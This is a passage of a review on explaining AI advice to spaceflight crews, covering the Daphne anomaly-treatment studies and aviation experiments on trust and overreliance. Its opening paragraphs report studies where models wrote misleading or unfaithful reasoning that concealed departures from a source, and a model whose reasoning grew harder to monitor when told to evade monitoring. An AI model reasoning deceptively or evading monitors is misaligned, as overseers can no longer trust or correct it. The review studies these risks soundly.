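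*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) shows two ways written reasoning can mislead. It tested whether models stay faithful to a source text, using some texts they tended to alter. One model usually wrote reasoning that dismissed the source as misinformation, then departed from it. Another discussed how the document was organised but never mentioned departing from its content. A third was faithful in about four fifths of cases. These were older models, so the rates may have changed. When a crew asks what a flight rule says, reasoning that dismisses the source may be as dangerous as reasoning that omits the departure, because it looks responsible and gives the crew no reason to open the rule itself.

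The problem has not clearly shrunk as models have become more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reported that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text and rated Astra as better behaved overall. A crew's AI adviser would not be told to evade monitoring, so the findings don't show that its explanations would be false. They do suggest that written reasoning can't be expected to become more revealing as models improve.

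Design changes may make models' reasoning even harder to read. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), safety experts worry that Astra's reported architecture will set a precedent, and that companies will extend it until models reason in steps that people can't read at all. This concern is about later models and is not a finding about Astra.

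Researchers have also tried to train models to give more faithful reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that each attempt optimises a particular proxy for faithfulness, and that the gains may not carry over to other measures. Tests of those measures are similarly limited, because researchers know the model's true reason only in tasks they have specially constructed. A good score on such tasks would be weak evidence about explanations of a scrubber fault.

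Consistency is a different property and is easier to measure. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) gave three open models a set of spacecraft anomalies and asked each for a decision, a confidence level and its reasoning. When the researchers repeated each case, an average of 99% of the answers matched the majority at a low-randomness setting and 96% at a higher one. Agreement fell most where the right decision was unclear. Disagreement between repeated answers could therefore be a useful warning, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would still score 100%.

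The safest way to use the reasons a language model gives is as a list of things to check. A reason such as "Rule 12 requires isolating the valve first" is useful if the crew can look up rule 12, whether or not the rule influenced the model's answer. The crew can't check a reason such as "My overall assessment favours the valve".

### Whether the advice itself holds up

Explanations matter more the more often the advice is wrong. BXS-Lab's *EVA-Bench*, a UC Davis test of language models on spacewalk tasks, is designed to measure the quality of that advice. It has 516 single questions and 135 complete missions, drawn from 84 public NASA documents. In the missions, a model uses simulated tools to look up procedures, read suit telemetry, carry out steps and call the ground, while the test introduces faults.

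The test scores each answer on correctness (35%), completeness (25%), relevance (20%) and cited evidence (20%), then multiplies the result by a safety factor. A major safety violation cuts a score of 0.90 to 0.27, and a critical one reduces it to zero. The test penalises missing evidence much less, since an otherwise perfect answer that cites none still scores 0.80.

UC Davis has reported, without giving numbers, that the models are weak at planning and contingencies, and this limits what explanations can do. Models already answer questions about what a procedure says well, and quoting the procedure makes those answers easy to check. When two faults interact and no procedure covers them, there may be no passage to quote.

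The nine models tested included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, which newer models have since overtaken. Claude Opus 4.6 was also a judge of the answers, although BXS-Lab removed the models' names first. Each combination of scenario and difficulty contains only three to ten complete missions, too few for firm conclusions about contingencies alone. The reference answers are public, so future models may have seen them during training.

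*Lunar-Bench* compares models with people on tasks from lunar missions. On its easiest level, the best model tested answered 47.8% correctly, against an average of 65.1% for human experts. Xiao and colleagues also scored the reasoning for "integrity", meaning whether it was factually grounded and internally valid. The best model scored 44.5 out of 100 and the experts 88.0, but the same model scored 90 for safety. Advice can thus stay within safety limits even when the reasoning behind it is poor. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The experts' error rate also suggests that some answers in the test are debatable.

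### Methods against operational needs

Computing power restricts the choice further. Xiao and colleagues note that the strongest models in their test run only on their providers' servers, so a crew could not use them without a connection. Open models can run on board, but they did worse in the test, and longer reasoning used more computing. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above, because nobody has tested all these methods on the same faults.

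| Method | Speed | Can the crew check it? | Is it faithful? | Onboard computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and fault trees | Very fast | Yes, step by step | Yes, if it shows the rules actually used | Very light |
| Likelihood scores | Fast to calculate and read | Partly; it names rival causes to test | Yes, if the software ranks causes by these scores | Usually light |
| LIME | Needs many runs of the software | Partly; it names readings to inspect | Approximate, and can vary between runs | Moderate |
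| SHAP | Fast for decision trees, often slow otherwise | Partly; it names readings to inspect | Accurate about the software only under its assumptions on missing readings | Light for trees, heavy for many other models |
| Counterfactuals | Fast to read, but the search can take time | Yes, if it names one reading that somebody can measure | Yes, about how the software would respond | Moderate |
| Similar past cases | Fast to find, slower to read | Yes, if the records are on board | Only if the software used those cases | Light, but needs an archive |
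| Safety monitor records | Mostly under two milliseconds in tests | Yes, against the limit and the current reading | Yes, about the monitor but not the controller | Light enough for tested space processors |
| Language-model reasons | Seconds or longer, and slow to read | Only where they cite readings or rules | Unproven | Heavy; the strongest models need a link to a server |

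## Experiments with simulated spacecraft tasks

In experiments with simulated spacecraft faults, explanations have raised people's trust in an AI adviser and helped them diagnose more faults correctly. The reported results don't show whether people also got better at rejecting wrong advice. Nearly all of this evidence concerns one assistant, Daphne, and the participants who used it were, at best, people similar to astronauts.

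### How Daphne handles a fault

With NASA funding, researchers at Texas A&M University developed Daphne-AT ("anomaly treatment") to help crews deal with life-support faults when mission control cannot assist. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Treatment in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Dutta, Balcells-Quintana et al., 2020) sets out the system's requirements and a plan to test it first in a laboratory and then in a spaceflight analog.

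*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the first complete version of Daphne. The assistant receives live readings from a simulated habitat and looks up information in a *knowledge graph*, a database of items and the links between them. The graph has several hundred items and links, which the team took largely from the habitat's written procedures. It links components to the faults they can develop, and faults to the procedures that resolve them.

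If the carbon dioxide scrubber stopped in a habitat that Daphne was monitoring, Daphne would alert the crew once the gas left its normal range. It would then suggest faults that could explain the abnormal readings and bring up the procedure for dealing with them. Versions with fuller explanations also give the likelihood of each cause and justify the figure. A justification that lists the readings and links used to produce the figure is as faithful as a printed rule, but like a rule, it can't cover a fault that nobody entered.

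The first version of the virtual assistant could not use information from the crew. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues give the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a broken sensor. An astronaut could find out which it was by inspecting the filter, but she had no way to enter the result. The team therefore began work on a version that would suggest the inspection and use the result to update its diagnosis. The same approach would help with the stuck valve, which someone could check by hand.

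### Students with and without the assistant

Daphne's first tests compared working with and without the assistant. Selva, Dutta and colleagues (2021) report a five-person pilot study in an earlier poster with the same title as the 2022 one. The team had written 18 fault scenarios and built a 3D simulation of the habitat in which participants could handle the equipment. After two hours of training, each participant worked on four faults with Daphne and four without. Participants seemed to resolve more faults with Daphne and to find the work less demanding. Selva and colleagues described the prototype's explanations as relatively unsophisticated.

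In the main laboratory study, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, Josan, Dutta and colleagues gave 12 participants five faults each to resolve with Daphne and five without. The participants had science or engineering backgrounds and an average age of about 25. One fault was a failure of the type of scrubber that the space station uses. The table shows averages with their standard errors.

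| Measure | With Daphne | Without Daphne | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 ± 0.3 | 2.7 ± 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Workload (NASA Task Load Index) | 45.5 ± 6.7 | 66.0 ± 4.8 | 0.002 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 5.2 ± 0.6 | 4.4 ± 0.7 | 0.052 |

The differences in performance and workload are large. Participants resolved 82% of the faults with Daphne and 54% without it. If the p value for faults resolved comes from a paired t-test, the average improvement was about 1.2 times the standard deviation of individual improvements, which is a very large effect for a study of this kind. At least nine of the 12 participants (more than 70%) considered Daphne reliable and trustworthy.

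The study tested all of Daphne's functions together. Daphne detected the fault, suggested a cause and found the procedure, and any of these could account for the improvement. The result therefore supports giving novices an assistant, but it is not evidence about whether the assistant should explain its output.

The findings on situation awareness became weaker over time. In a 2022 conference abstract, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance, workload and situation awareness. But the p value of 0.052 in the table falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. According to Texas A&M Engineering, the university's news service, the researchers later concluded in a journal paper that situation awareness had not changed significantly. The abstract was too optimistic about situation awareness, so the abstracts of the later studies on explanations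 also deserve some caution.

### Crews in an analog

NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) is a habitat at the Johnson Space Center where four people live for 45 days at a time. Daphne's designers began testing it there in late 2021. In the first mission with Daphne, each crew member worked individually on six faults, using Daphne for three of them. The four then worked together on six harder faults, again using Daphne for three.

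HERA exposed practical problems that had not come up in the laboratory. Crew members needed to talk to Daphne while their hands were busy with hardware, and the system needed a wake word to detect when someone was addressing it. Speech recognition got much worse inside the habitat, probably because of echoes. The system also confused words that sound alike, such as "two" and "too". Dutta and colleagues dropped the language interface for this campaign. This was a real loss because an explanation that an astronaut can only read on a screen is less useful halfway through a repair.

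Despite the big improvement in the laboratory, Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne had no significant effect on how long participants in HERA took to resolve faults. The HERA participants included NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, whereas the laboratory participants were all graduate students. Daniel Selva, who led the project, thinks differences in training and experience are part of the reason. The HERA crews also had more time with Daphne and more chances to work on different faults. Notes for *More AI in Space*, TWiT's 2025 podcast interview with Selva, describe the results with experienced crews as mixed and list trust and task complexity as other influences.

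Another likely reason is that Daphne's knowledge came largely from HERA's own procedures, so a crew trained on them learns much less from it than a student who has never seen them. The finding also concerns only time, so it doesn't rule out benefits such as fewer mistakes. Nor does it prove that the effect on time was zero, since sixteen people with three faults in each condition would produce only 48 individual times per condition, and some faults take much longer than others.

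Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, compared laboratory and HERA participants' trust in Daphne on the Jian scale. The 12 laboratory participants averaged 30.7, while 16 HERA participants averaged 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as a crew. Josan's figures come from four missions, while Texas A&M Engineering counts eight crews, so the two accounts may cover different parts of the project.

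*Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) reports lower trust scores for Daphne among the people it calls experts than among those it calls novices. For people working alone, the difference between the two settings was 4.7 points, with a standard error of about 4.1, so it could easily be chance. Crews working together gave higher scores. Talking to colleagues may have made them more comfortable with Daphne, but they were also dealing with different faults, and in the first mission they had already used Daphne on their own. Even a reliable difference would not show whose trust was more appropriate without a record of how often Daphne was right.

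### Adding explanations

In the first Daphne study of explanations, *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) had people work with Daphne in two sessions. In one session it gave a diagnosis and a recommendation, and in the other it also explained the diagnosis. This design isolates the effect of explanations, which the baseline study did not do. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness, but their abstract contains neither the number of participants nor any results.

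According to the abstract, the researchers wanted explanations in the hope that they would help establish trust and make crews more likely to follow the assistant's recommendations. This aim differs from calibrating trust, because a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would also achieve it.

*Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 30 people to three groups, whose assistant had high, medium or low accuracy. Because accuracy varied, the study could have tested calibration. Each person completed one session with explanations and one without. The researchers recorded how many faults people diagnosed correctly and how long they took, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and people's confidence in their own answers.

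Performance, trust, situation awareness and confidence were all higher with explanations. The assistant's accuracy significantly affected performance, workload and confidence, but not trust or situation awareness. These results come from the abstract, which contains no averages, effect sizes or accuracy percentages.

Explanations raised trust, but making the assistant more accurate did not raise it significantly. If trust was in fact the same at every level of accuracy, it was badly calibrated, and the explanations could have helped one group and harmed another while raising average trust.

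However, the study is too small to show that accuracy makes no difference to trust. With ten people in each group, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. In the baseline study, the average trust score was 31 and the standard deviation was about 10 points. If scores in the 2025 study varied as much, people with the accurate assistant would have had to score about 13 points higher than people with the inaccurate one for the study to have that chance of detecting the difference. It would have missed a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 5 points, about four times in five.

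The study was much better at detecting an effect of explanations on trust than an effect of accuracy. All 30 people worked both with and without explanations, so the researchers could compare each person's trust in the two conditions. This gave the study an 80% chance of detecting an average change of only about half the standard deviation of people's individual changes. Because the study had a poor chance of detecting an effect of accuracy, its results don't show that explanations matter more to trust than accuracy does.

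Participants may also have had no way of knowing how accurate their assistant was. Each used an assistant with only one level of accuracy. If a session contained five faults, as in the baseline study, a participant would see ten diagnoses in total. An assistant with 80% accuracy would make two mistakes on average, and one with 60% accuracy would make four. Participants could notice these mistakes only if they learned afterwards which diagnoses were wrong. If they didn't, the flat trust scores would reflect this lack of feedback and provide little evidence of how participants judged the assistant's accuracy.

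Participants were less confident in their own answers when the assistant was less accurate, which suggests that they may have doubted particular diagnoses without rating the whole system as less trustworthy. A trust questionnaire at the end of a session would miss this kind of case-by-case calibration. But confidence could also have fallen because an inaccurate assistant made the work harder, which would fit the effect on workload.

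### Better performance without better judgement

People made more correct diagnoses, which looks like stronger evidence for explanations. But the listed measures don't include how often people followed wrong advice, and the number of correct diagnoses is not a substitute.

In the baseline study, participants resolved 54% of the faults without Daphne. If the assistant is right more than 54% of the time, people at that level get better results by following more of its advice, even if they follow good and bad advice equally often.

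In the hypothetical example below, explanations raise the share of recommendations people follow from 60% to 80%, whether or not the recommendations are right. When people reject a recommendation, they find the right answer 54% of the time. The three accuracy levels are invented.

| Assistant's accuracy | Correct diagnoses without explanations | Correct diagnoses with explanations | Wrong advice followed |
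|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 83% | Up from 60% to 80% |
| 70% | 64% | 67% | Up from 60% to 80% |
| 50% | 52% | 51% | Up from 60% to 80% |
| Average | 64% | 67% | Up from 60% to 80% |

A study of operators doing simulated spacecraft tasks would report that explanations improved trust and performance, and that accuracy also affected performance. But the explanations would not have taught anyone to recognise a bad diagnosis, and overreliance would have risen by a third.

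The explanations in the 2025 study may instead have drawn attention to evidence that people would otherwise have overlooked, and helped them reject some wrong diagnoses. Results for the group with the least accurate assistant could help distinguish the two possibilities. If that assistant was right less often than its users would have been alone, persuading them to follow it would have lowered their performance. A clear improvement in that group would suggest that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The abstract gives only the overall effect of explanations, so it leaves the question open.

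The higher ratings for situation awareness aren't conclusive either, because participants rated their own awareness, and an explanation can make people feel they understand a fault when they don't.

### When the assistant is unsure

*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026) reports the next Daphne experiment, which compared basic and advanced explanations. Each participant completed one session with each type. Basic explanations described the likelihood of each cause of a fault in words, while advanced ones gave numerical likelihoods and detailed justifications. Each session had a balanced mix of diagnoses with high and low uncertainty.

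Task performance, trust, reliance on Daphne's recommendations, satisfaction and self-reported confidence were all significantly worse when uncertainty was high. Advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving performance in these cases. This fits the prediction that explanations help most when the task is hard, and it is probably the most encouraging result in the Daphne series. The abstract again has no sample size or effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

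More detail can help when the leading causes are about equally likely. Suppose Daphne gives a 45% probability to a stuck valve, 40% to a dead blower and 15% to a faulty sensor. A display that calls the valve "likely" and the blower "possible" hides how close the first two are. The percentages show that the crew should consider both, and a justification might show that the two causes would produce different airflow, which the crew can check. If Daphne gives the valve 95%, the extra detail makes little difference because most people would choose the valve anyway.

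The experiment can't show which part of the advanced explanations was responsible, because they added numbers and justifications together. A designer would want to know whether the numbers alone would be enough, since they take much less time to read. The experiment also can't show whether the basic explanations were better or worse than a diagnosis alone, because every session included explanations.

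The decline in reliance under high uncertainty may be desirable. If Daphne is right 95% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, and 45% of the time when it reports 45%, a sensible person follows its first choice less often when the reported confidence is lower. Trust that falls in the same cases would also be a more direct sign of calibration than anything in the 2025 results, because people here could see that the assistant was unsure, while in the earlier study they may have had to judge its accuracy themselves.

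But the drop in reliance is useful only if people mostly stopped following wrong recommendations. They might have become more hesitant about all of Daphne's uncertain advice, even when it was right. Dutta and colleagues measured reliance, which earlier Daphne studies apparently did not, but their abstract does not report reliance on right and wrong advice separately. If the researchers recorded each choice, they could calculate both rates for each kind of explanation without a new experiment.

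A wrong diagnosis that Daphne presents with high confidence is a different and more dangerous problem. If a broken sensor makes the evidence for a stuck valve look overwhelming, both the numbers and the justification would support the wrong diagnosis. Experiments to test this would need faults that Daphne misdiagnoses with high confidence, and participants who could discover the error.

### Comparing types of explanation in a moving task

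*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) addressed the question outside the Daphne project. It compared types of explanation in a dynamic simulator and examined performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. The paper appeared online in June 2026. Its index entries list the aim and measures but no findings, so they are not evidence for or against any type of explanation.

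The design is a useful addition because it measures preference as well as performance. Operators' requests are designers' main guide to what an explanation should contain, but the health care professionals in van der Waa and colleagues' study praised explanations they hardly read. If participants preferred one type of explanation but performed better with another, designers would have reason to rely less on interviews. A moving task is also a harder test of long explanations, because the situation changes while people read. However, the five measures don't include a separate count of how often people followed wrong advice, so higher trust would need to be interpreted as carefully as in the Daphne studies.

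### Trust in a tool that never failed

Software features other than explanations can also affect trust. At NASA's Ames Research Center, Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski studied Playbook, a tool that would let astronauts plan their own day (*The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy*). Currently, a large team of flight controllers writes the astronauts' timetable. If astronauts get ahead or fall behind, they work out the changes with the ground, which would mean long waits on a distant mission.

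Thirty-one people used the scheduling software Playbook remotely. They dragged 24 activities onto a timeline, and the software highlighted any activity that broke a constraint. One group filled a nearly empty schedule, while the other rearranged an existing one to fit in the most important activities. Each person completed nine trials and had to finish each schedule without breaking any constraints. Participants rated their workload after each trial and completed the Jian trust scale and a usability questionnaire at the end.

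They trusted Playbook a great deal. The average was 5.94 out of 7, with almost no difference between the two groups. Trust had no significant correlation with people's general tendency to trust automation, their confidence with technology, their workload or their scheduling experience. It did correlate with how people rated the software:

| Aspect of usability | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
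| Attractiveness | 0.69 |
| Dependability | 0.67 |
| Efficiency | 0.64 |
| Stimulation | 0.59 |
| Novelty | 0.51 |
| Perspicuity (how easy it is to understand and learn) | 0.41 |

Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with trust and perspicuity the weakest, which counts slightly against the idea that people come to trust a system mainly by understanding it. This fits Lee and See's warning that people judge automation partly by how it makes them feel. With so few participants, though, the ranking could easily change in another sample.

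The correlations also don't show that usability produced the trust. People filled in both questionnaires at the end, and someone who had enjoyed the session might give high marks on everything. The questionnaires also overlap, since both ask in some form whether the software is dependable. Where the study found no significant correlation, that is only weak evidence that no link exists. With 31 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be significant, so the study would probably have missed a modest link with general trust in automation. Marquez and colleagues point out that workload and experience may have varied too little to support strong claims.

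Playbook was reliable throughout the experiment, so high trust was reasonable. But the experiment couldn't show whether people would have trusted the software less if it had started to miss violations, and it didn't compare conditions with and without explanations. Marquez and colleagues suggest that user-friendly features might help to calibrate trust, but their results give more reason to worry that such features could make trust less well calibrated. If people trust pleasant software regardless of how well it works, a well-designed interface would make unreliable software more dangerous.

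A rough comparison with Daphne shows that a trust score means little without a record of reliability. Josan's scores make most sense as the total for the seven trust statements on the Jian scale minus the total for the five suspicion statements, which can range from −28 to 44. Scored that way, Playbook would get about 31, almost exactly what Daphne got in the laboratory. The two tools probably don't deserve the same trust, because Playbook checked a schedule against known constraints and never failed, while Daphne had to suggest causes for faults.

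### How far the results apply to astronauts

The students in the baseline study had the right technical background for spaceflight, but astronauts also spend years learning the vehicle and practising with the people who run it. This could change the effect of explanations in either direction. Someone who knows how a scrubber works is more likely to notice that a reason makes no sense, but is also more likely to know the answer already and have less use for the advice or the explanation. The HERA results point towards the second possibility for the assistant as a whole, but neither account compares crews with and without explanations, so the effect of the explanations themselves can't be determined from these results.

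Novices may also learn things from an explanation that astronauts would have learned before launch. A student who reads that low airflow and normal power suggest a clogged filter can use that knowledge on the next fault, whether or not she trusts the assistant. Some of the improvement in the 2025 study could have come from this learning.

The faults in the Daphne experiments have known causes, and participants in the baseline studies resolved them by following written procedures. Scoring requires this, and many real faults are similar. But flight controllers are most valuable when a fault fits no procedure or when two faults interact. In such cases, an assistant whose graph consists of known faults would probably give its worst advice, and a convincing explanation would do the most damage.

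Participants in a laboratory know that something is about to break. They see five faults in a session, while a crew on the way to Mars might see five urgent ones in three years. A participant who has just used Daphne on four faults remembers where it went wrong, but a crew that last used it eight months ago has to rely on a general impression and might be much readier to accept its recommendations. Participants also have less reason than a crew to check the advice, because a mistaken repair in the laboratory uses up no spare parts.

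UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming in the Aerospace Research Simulator* describes a full mock-up called the Air Revitalization Rack, with identical copies in California and Colorado. It has digital controls and parts that people can reach and replace, so researchers could have participants carry out the repair that an adviser recommends. They could also test whether participants perform a physical check when an explanation points to one.

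HERA is still the most realistic setting that the Daphne team has used, but its crews are small. Suppose 16 people each handled six faults alone, always with Daphne, that Daphne was wrong about two of the six, and that half of its recommendations came with explanations. The researchers would have 16 wrong recommendations with explanations and 16 without. If explanations cut overreliance in half, from 60% to 30%, a standard statistical test would detect this only about 40% of the time. With 32 people, or eight crews, the chance would rise to roughly 70%. Both figures treat every decision as independent, which is optimistic because each person makes several. A single HERA campaign could therefore miss even a very large improvement in calibration, and researchers would need to plan the study across several campaigns from the start.

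## Experiments with pilots, air traffic controllers and vehicle supervisors

The experiments with Daphne do not settle whether explanations help people reject wrong advice. Researchers in aviation and the supervision of uncrewed vehicles have tested this more directly in some experiments by counting responses to right and wrong advice separately. When people could see how an aid had reached its advice, they usually accepted more of the right advice and often decided faster, but they seldom rejected more of the wrong advice. Most of these experiments varied the aid's transparency as a whole, not just whether it gave reasons, and the clearest results come from experiments with students.

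### A flight planner that always gave its best option

NASA's Ames Research Center tested the effects of transparency on 12 airline pilots in 2016. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had them act as a ground operator who had to divert six aircraft quickly. For each aircraft, software called the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommended an airport and runway. The pilots used three versions of its display. The first showed only the recommendation and basic facts about the runway. The second added the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55%, and the third also gave the reasons for that estimate, such as the weather on the approach. With all three, pilots could look up the weather reports and charts themselves.

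Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave its reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. Their checking also changed, depending partly on whether the planner's best option was low risk (at least an 80% chance of landing on the first attempt) or high risk (a 40% to 65% chance).

| What pilots did | Recommendation only | With the chance of success, with or without reasons |
|---|---|---|
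| Checked the underlying data, low risk | 61–65% | 28–34% |
| Checked the underlying data, high risk | 61–65% | 41–44% |
| Explored other airports, low risk | 74% | 37–38% |
| Explored other airports, high risk | 73% | 76–78% |

Pilots checked less when they saw a single percentage, and adding the reasons made almost no further difference.

The paper's abstract states that pilots agreed with the planner more often when it was more transparent, but the statistical test found no significant effect. Even a clear increase would have revealed little about whether pilots' trust was well calibrated, because the planner always recommended the best option it could find. Pilots who checked its recommendations less did no worse as a result, and the experiment couldn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

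Pilots followed high-risk recommendations less often (73–86%) than low-risk ones (79–95%). They may have taken a low chance of success as a sign of poor advice, although every alternative was worse by the planner's estimates. A crew could make the same mistake with a repair that has a 55% chance of working. A display could guard against this by also showing the alternatives' chances of success. In other respects, the pilots' task was more like a flight controller's than a crew's, because they made many short, similar decisions about vehicles they were not in.

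### Wrong advice about ice

Two experiments on aircraft icing were better suited to showing what happens when advice is unreliable. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing the problem, and nine had a command display showing what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots who had them did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display or the icing condition was unfamiliar.

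In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006), McGuirl and Sarter studied pilots using a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice but sometimes gave wrong advice. Some pilots had only a figure for its overall reliability, while others saw a graph of its confidence, which changed with the situation. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) that the pilots with the graph were less prone to automation bias. But a common strategy among them was to reject all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

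That strategy can easily lead to worse decisions. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, a pilot who always rejects it will be right only 40% of the time. Low confidence is more useful as a reason to check the advice than as a reason to reject it.

Handling ice is probably the task in these experiments most similar to dealing with a life-support fault, because the pilot has to work out what is wrong with her own vehicle and respond before it gets worse. McGuirl and Sarter's result is therefore encouraging for confidence displays on spacecraft, provided that the software's confidence is accurate. The result doesn't show that giving reasons would have the same effect.

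### Recommendations or support for the pilot's own reasoning

Incorrect command displays did more harm than incorrect status displays, which suggests that software might serve pilots better by helping them reason than by giving them an answer. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose an alternative airport after an engine failure, a passenger's heart attack and the closure of their destination.

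All the pilots had a tablet with a table of nearby airports. Eight had no further help. Eight got up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. Another eight saw coloured hints marking possible problems at each airport, even during normal flight, but got no recommendations. The last eight had the hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

In the third scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the software recommended Hanover, but it did not account for other Hamburg-bound aircraft diverting there too. Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering that traffic.

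| Help from AI | Overreliant pilots | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase in overreliance with recommendations alone was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The differences between the three AI versions could be due to chance, since the same one-sided test gives a p value of about 0.16 for six of eight against three of eight. Each pilot also faced only one misleading recommendation.

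The researchers had told the pilots that the software considered only what the table showed, and the table did not show traffic. Six of the eight pilots who received recommendations still overlooked traffic. The two who thought of it had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options. Telling people about a system's limits may not be enough if they have to remember those limits at the right moment.

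Hints could mislead pilots too. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Many pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

Seventeen of the 32 pilots wanted to know exactly what the software took into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Only three wondered why it had recommended a particular airport, which suggests that the pilots wanted something different from most AI explanations. A crew might similarly want to know whether a carbon dioxide forecast assumes that everyone is resting.

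All three AI versions used coloured highlights to show how the software had assessed the airports, so the experiment compares ways of helping pilots and does not isolate the effect of explanations. It offers some support for informing people before an emergency. After the heart attack, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although this result was only suggestive (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots who had both had already settled on a plan during normal flight and used the recommendation to confirm it. A crew travelling to Mars would have months to follow an adviser's running assessment of the ship, but might stop checking it. The pilots faced little risk of this because their emergencies began within minutes.

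### A heat map for air traffic controllers

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, varied the explanation while keeping the AI the same. In a simulator in Toulouse, they tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the end of their training. An algorithm worked out how to keep aircraft from coming too close together. One display showed its solution, with the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other added a heat map of the routes the algorithm had tried, green where they were safe and red where they led to a conflict. A controller could use the map to see why an aircraft should turn right rather than left.

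Cartocci and colleagues estimated workload from brain activity and found that it was lower with the heat map, although the type of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the measure. Controllers were also more willing to use the system when it included the heat map, but they did not expect the heat map to improve their work.

Students were keener on the AI than experts were, with either display. There was no statistical evidence that the heat map affected the two groups differently, but with 21 people, only a very large difference was likely to show. The evidence for a difference comes from interviews, in which students generally liked the heat map and experts ultimately favoured the plain display. The experts worried that the heat map would clutter the screen and hide critical information.

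The same experts said they needed more explainability before they could trust the AI. These views are compatible if explanations belong mainly in training and planning, where the controllers thought the heat map would be most valuable. Astronauts' preferences may be more like the experts' than the students'.

The researchers did not measure speed, accuracy or errors, so the experiment does not show that the heat map improved decisions. The lower workload could mean that participants did less checking. The task is also only moderately similar to a crew's work. Keeping aircraft apart requires planning movements, as docking does, but a crew with a stuck valve first has to find out what is wrong.

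### Choosing between uncrewed vehicles

A series of experiments at the University of Western Australia tests calibration more directly. Participants choose between two uncrewed vehicles for a mission, such as an aircraft and a boat. They compare travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and the importance of each criterion varies by mission. They also consider factors such as rain on the route. Software called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

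When the Recommender is wrong, it has missed a factor or miscalculated its effect. The most transparent display shows a symbol for each factor that the software counted and how much that factor added or subtracted. Anyone who compares this display with the map can find the mistake. The display is therefore faithful and can be checked within seconds, which is close to the ideal explanation that Fok and Weld describe.

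In Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds for each. The Recommender was right 75% of the time. Students used the transparent display for half of the missions and a display that showed only how much weight the software gave to each criterion for the other half.

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
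| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The increase in how often operators accepted right advice was statistically significant, but the change in how often they rejected wrong advice was not. Transparency slightly reduced both the time they took and their workload.

A standard formula from signal detection theory separates people's ability to tell good advice from bad from their general readiness to agree:

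*d*′ = *z*(share of right advice accepted) − *z*(share of wrong advice accepted).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and with the percentages in the table it rises from 1.66 to 1.95. If the display had only made students readier to agree, *d*′ would have stayed at 1.66, and students who accepted 91% of the right advice would have accepted about 37% of the wrong advice. They accepted 27%, so the display did improve their discrimination. They accepted more of the right advice than before and almost the same share of the wrong advice.

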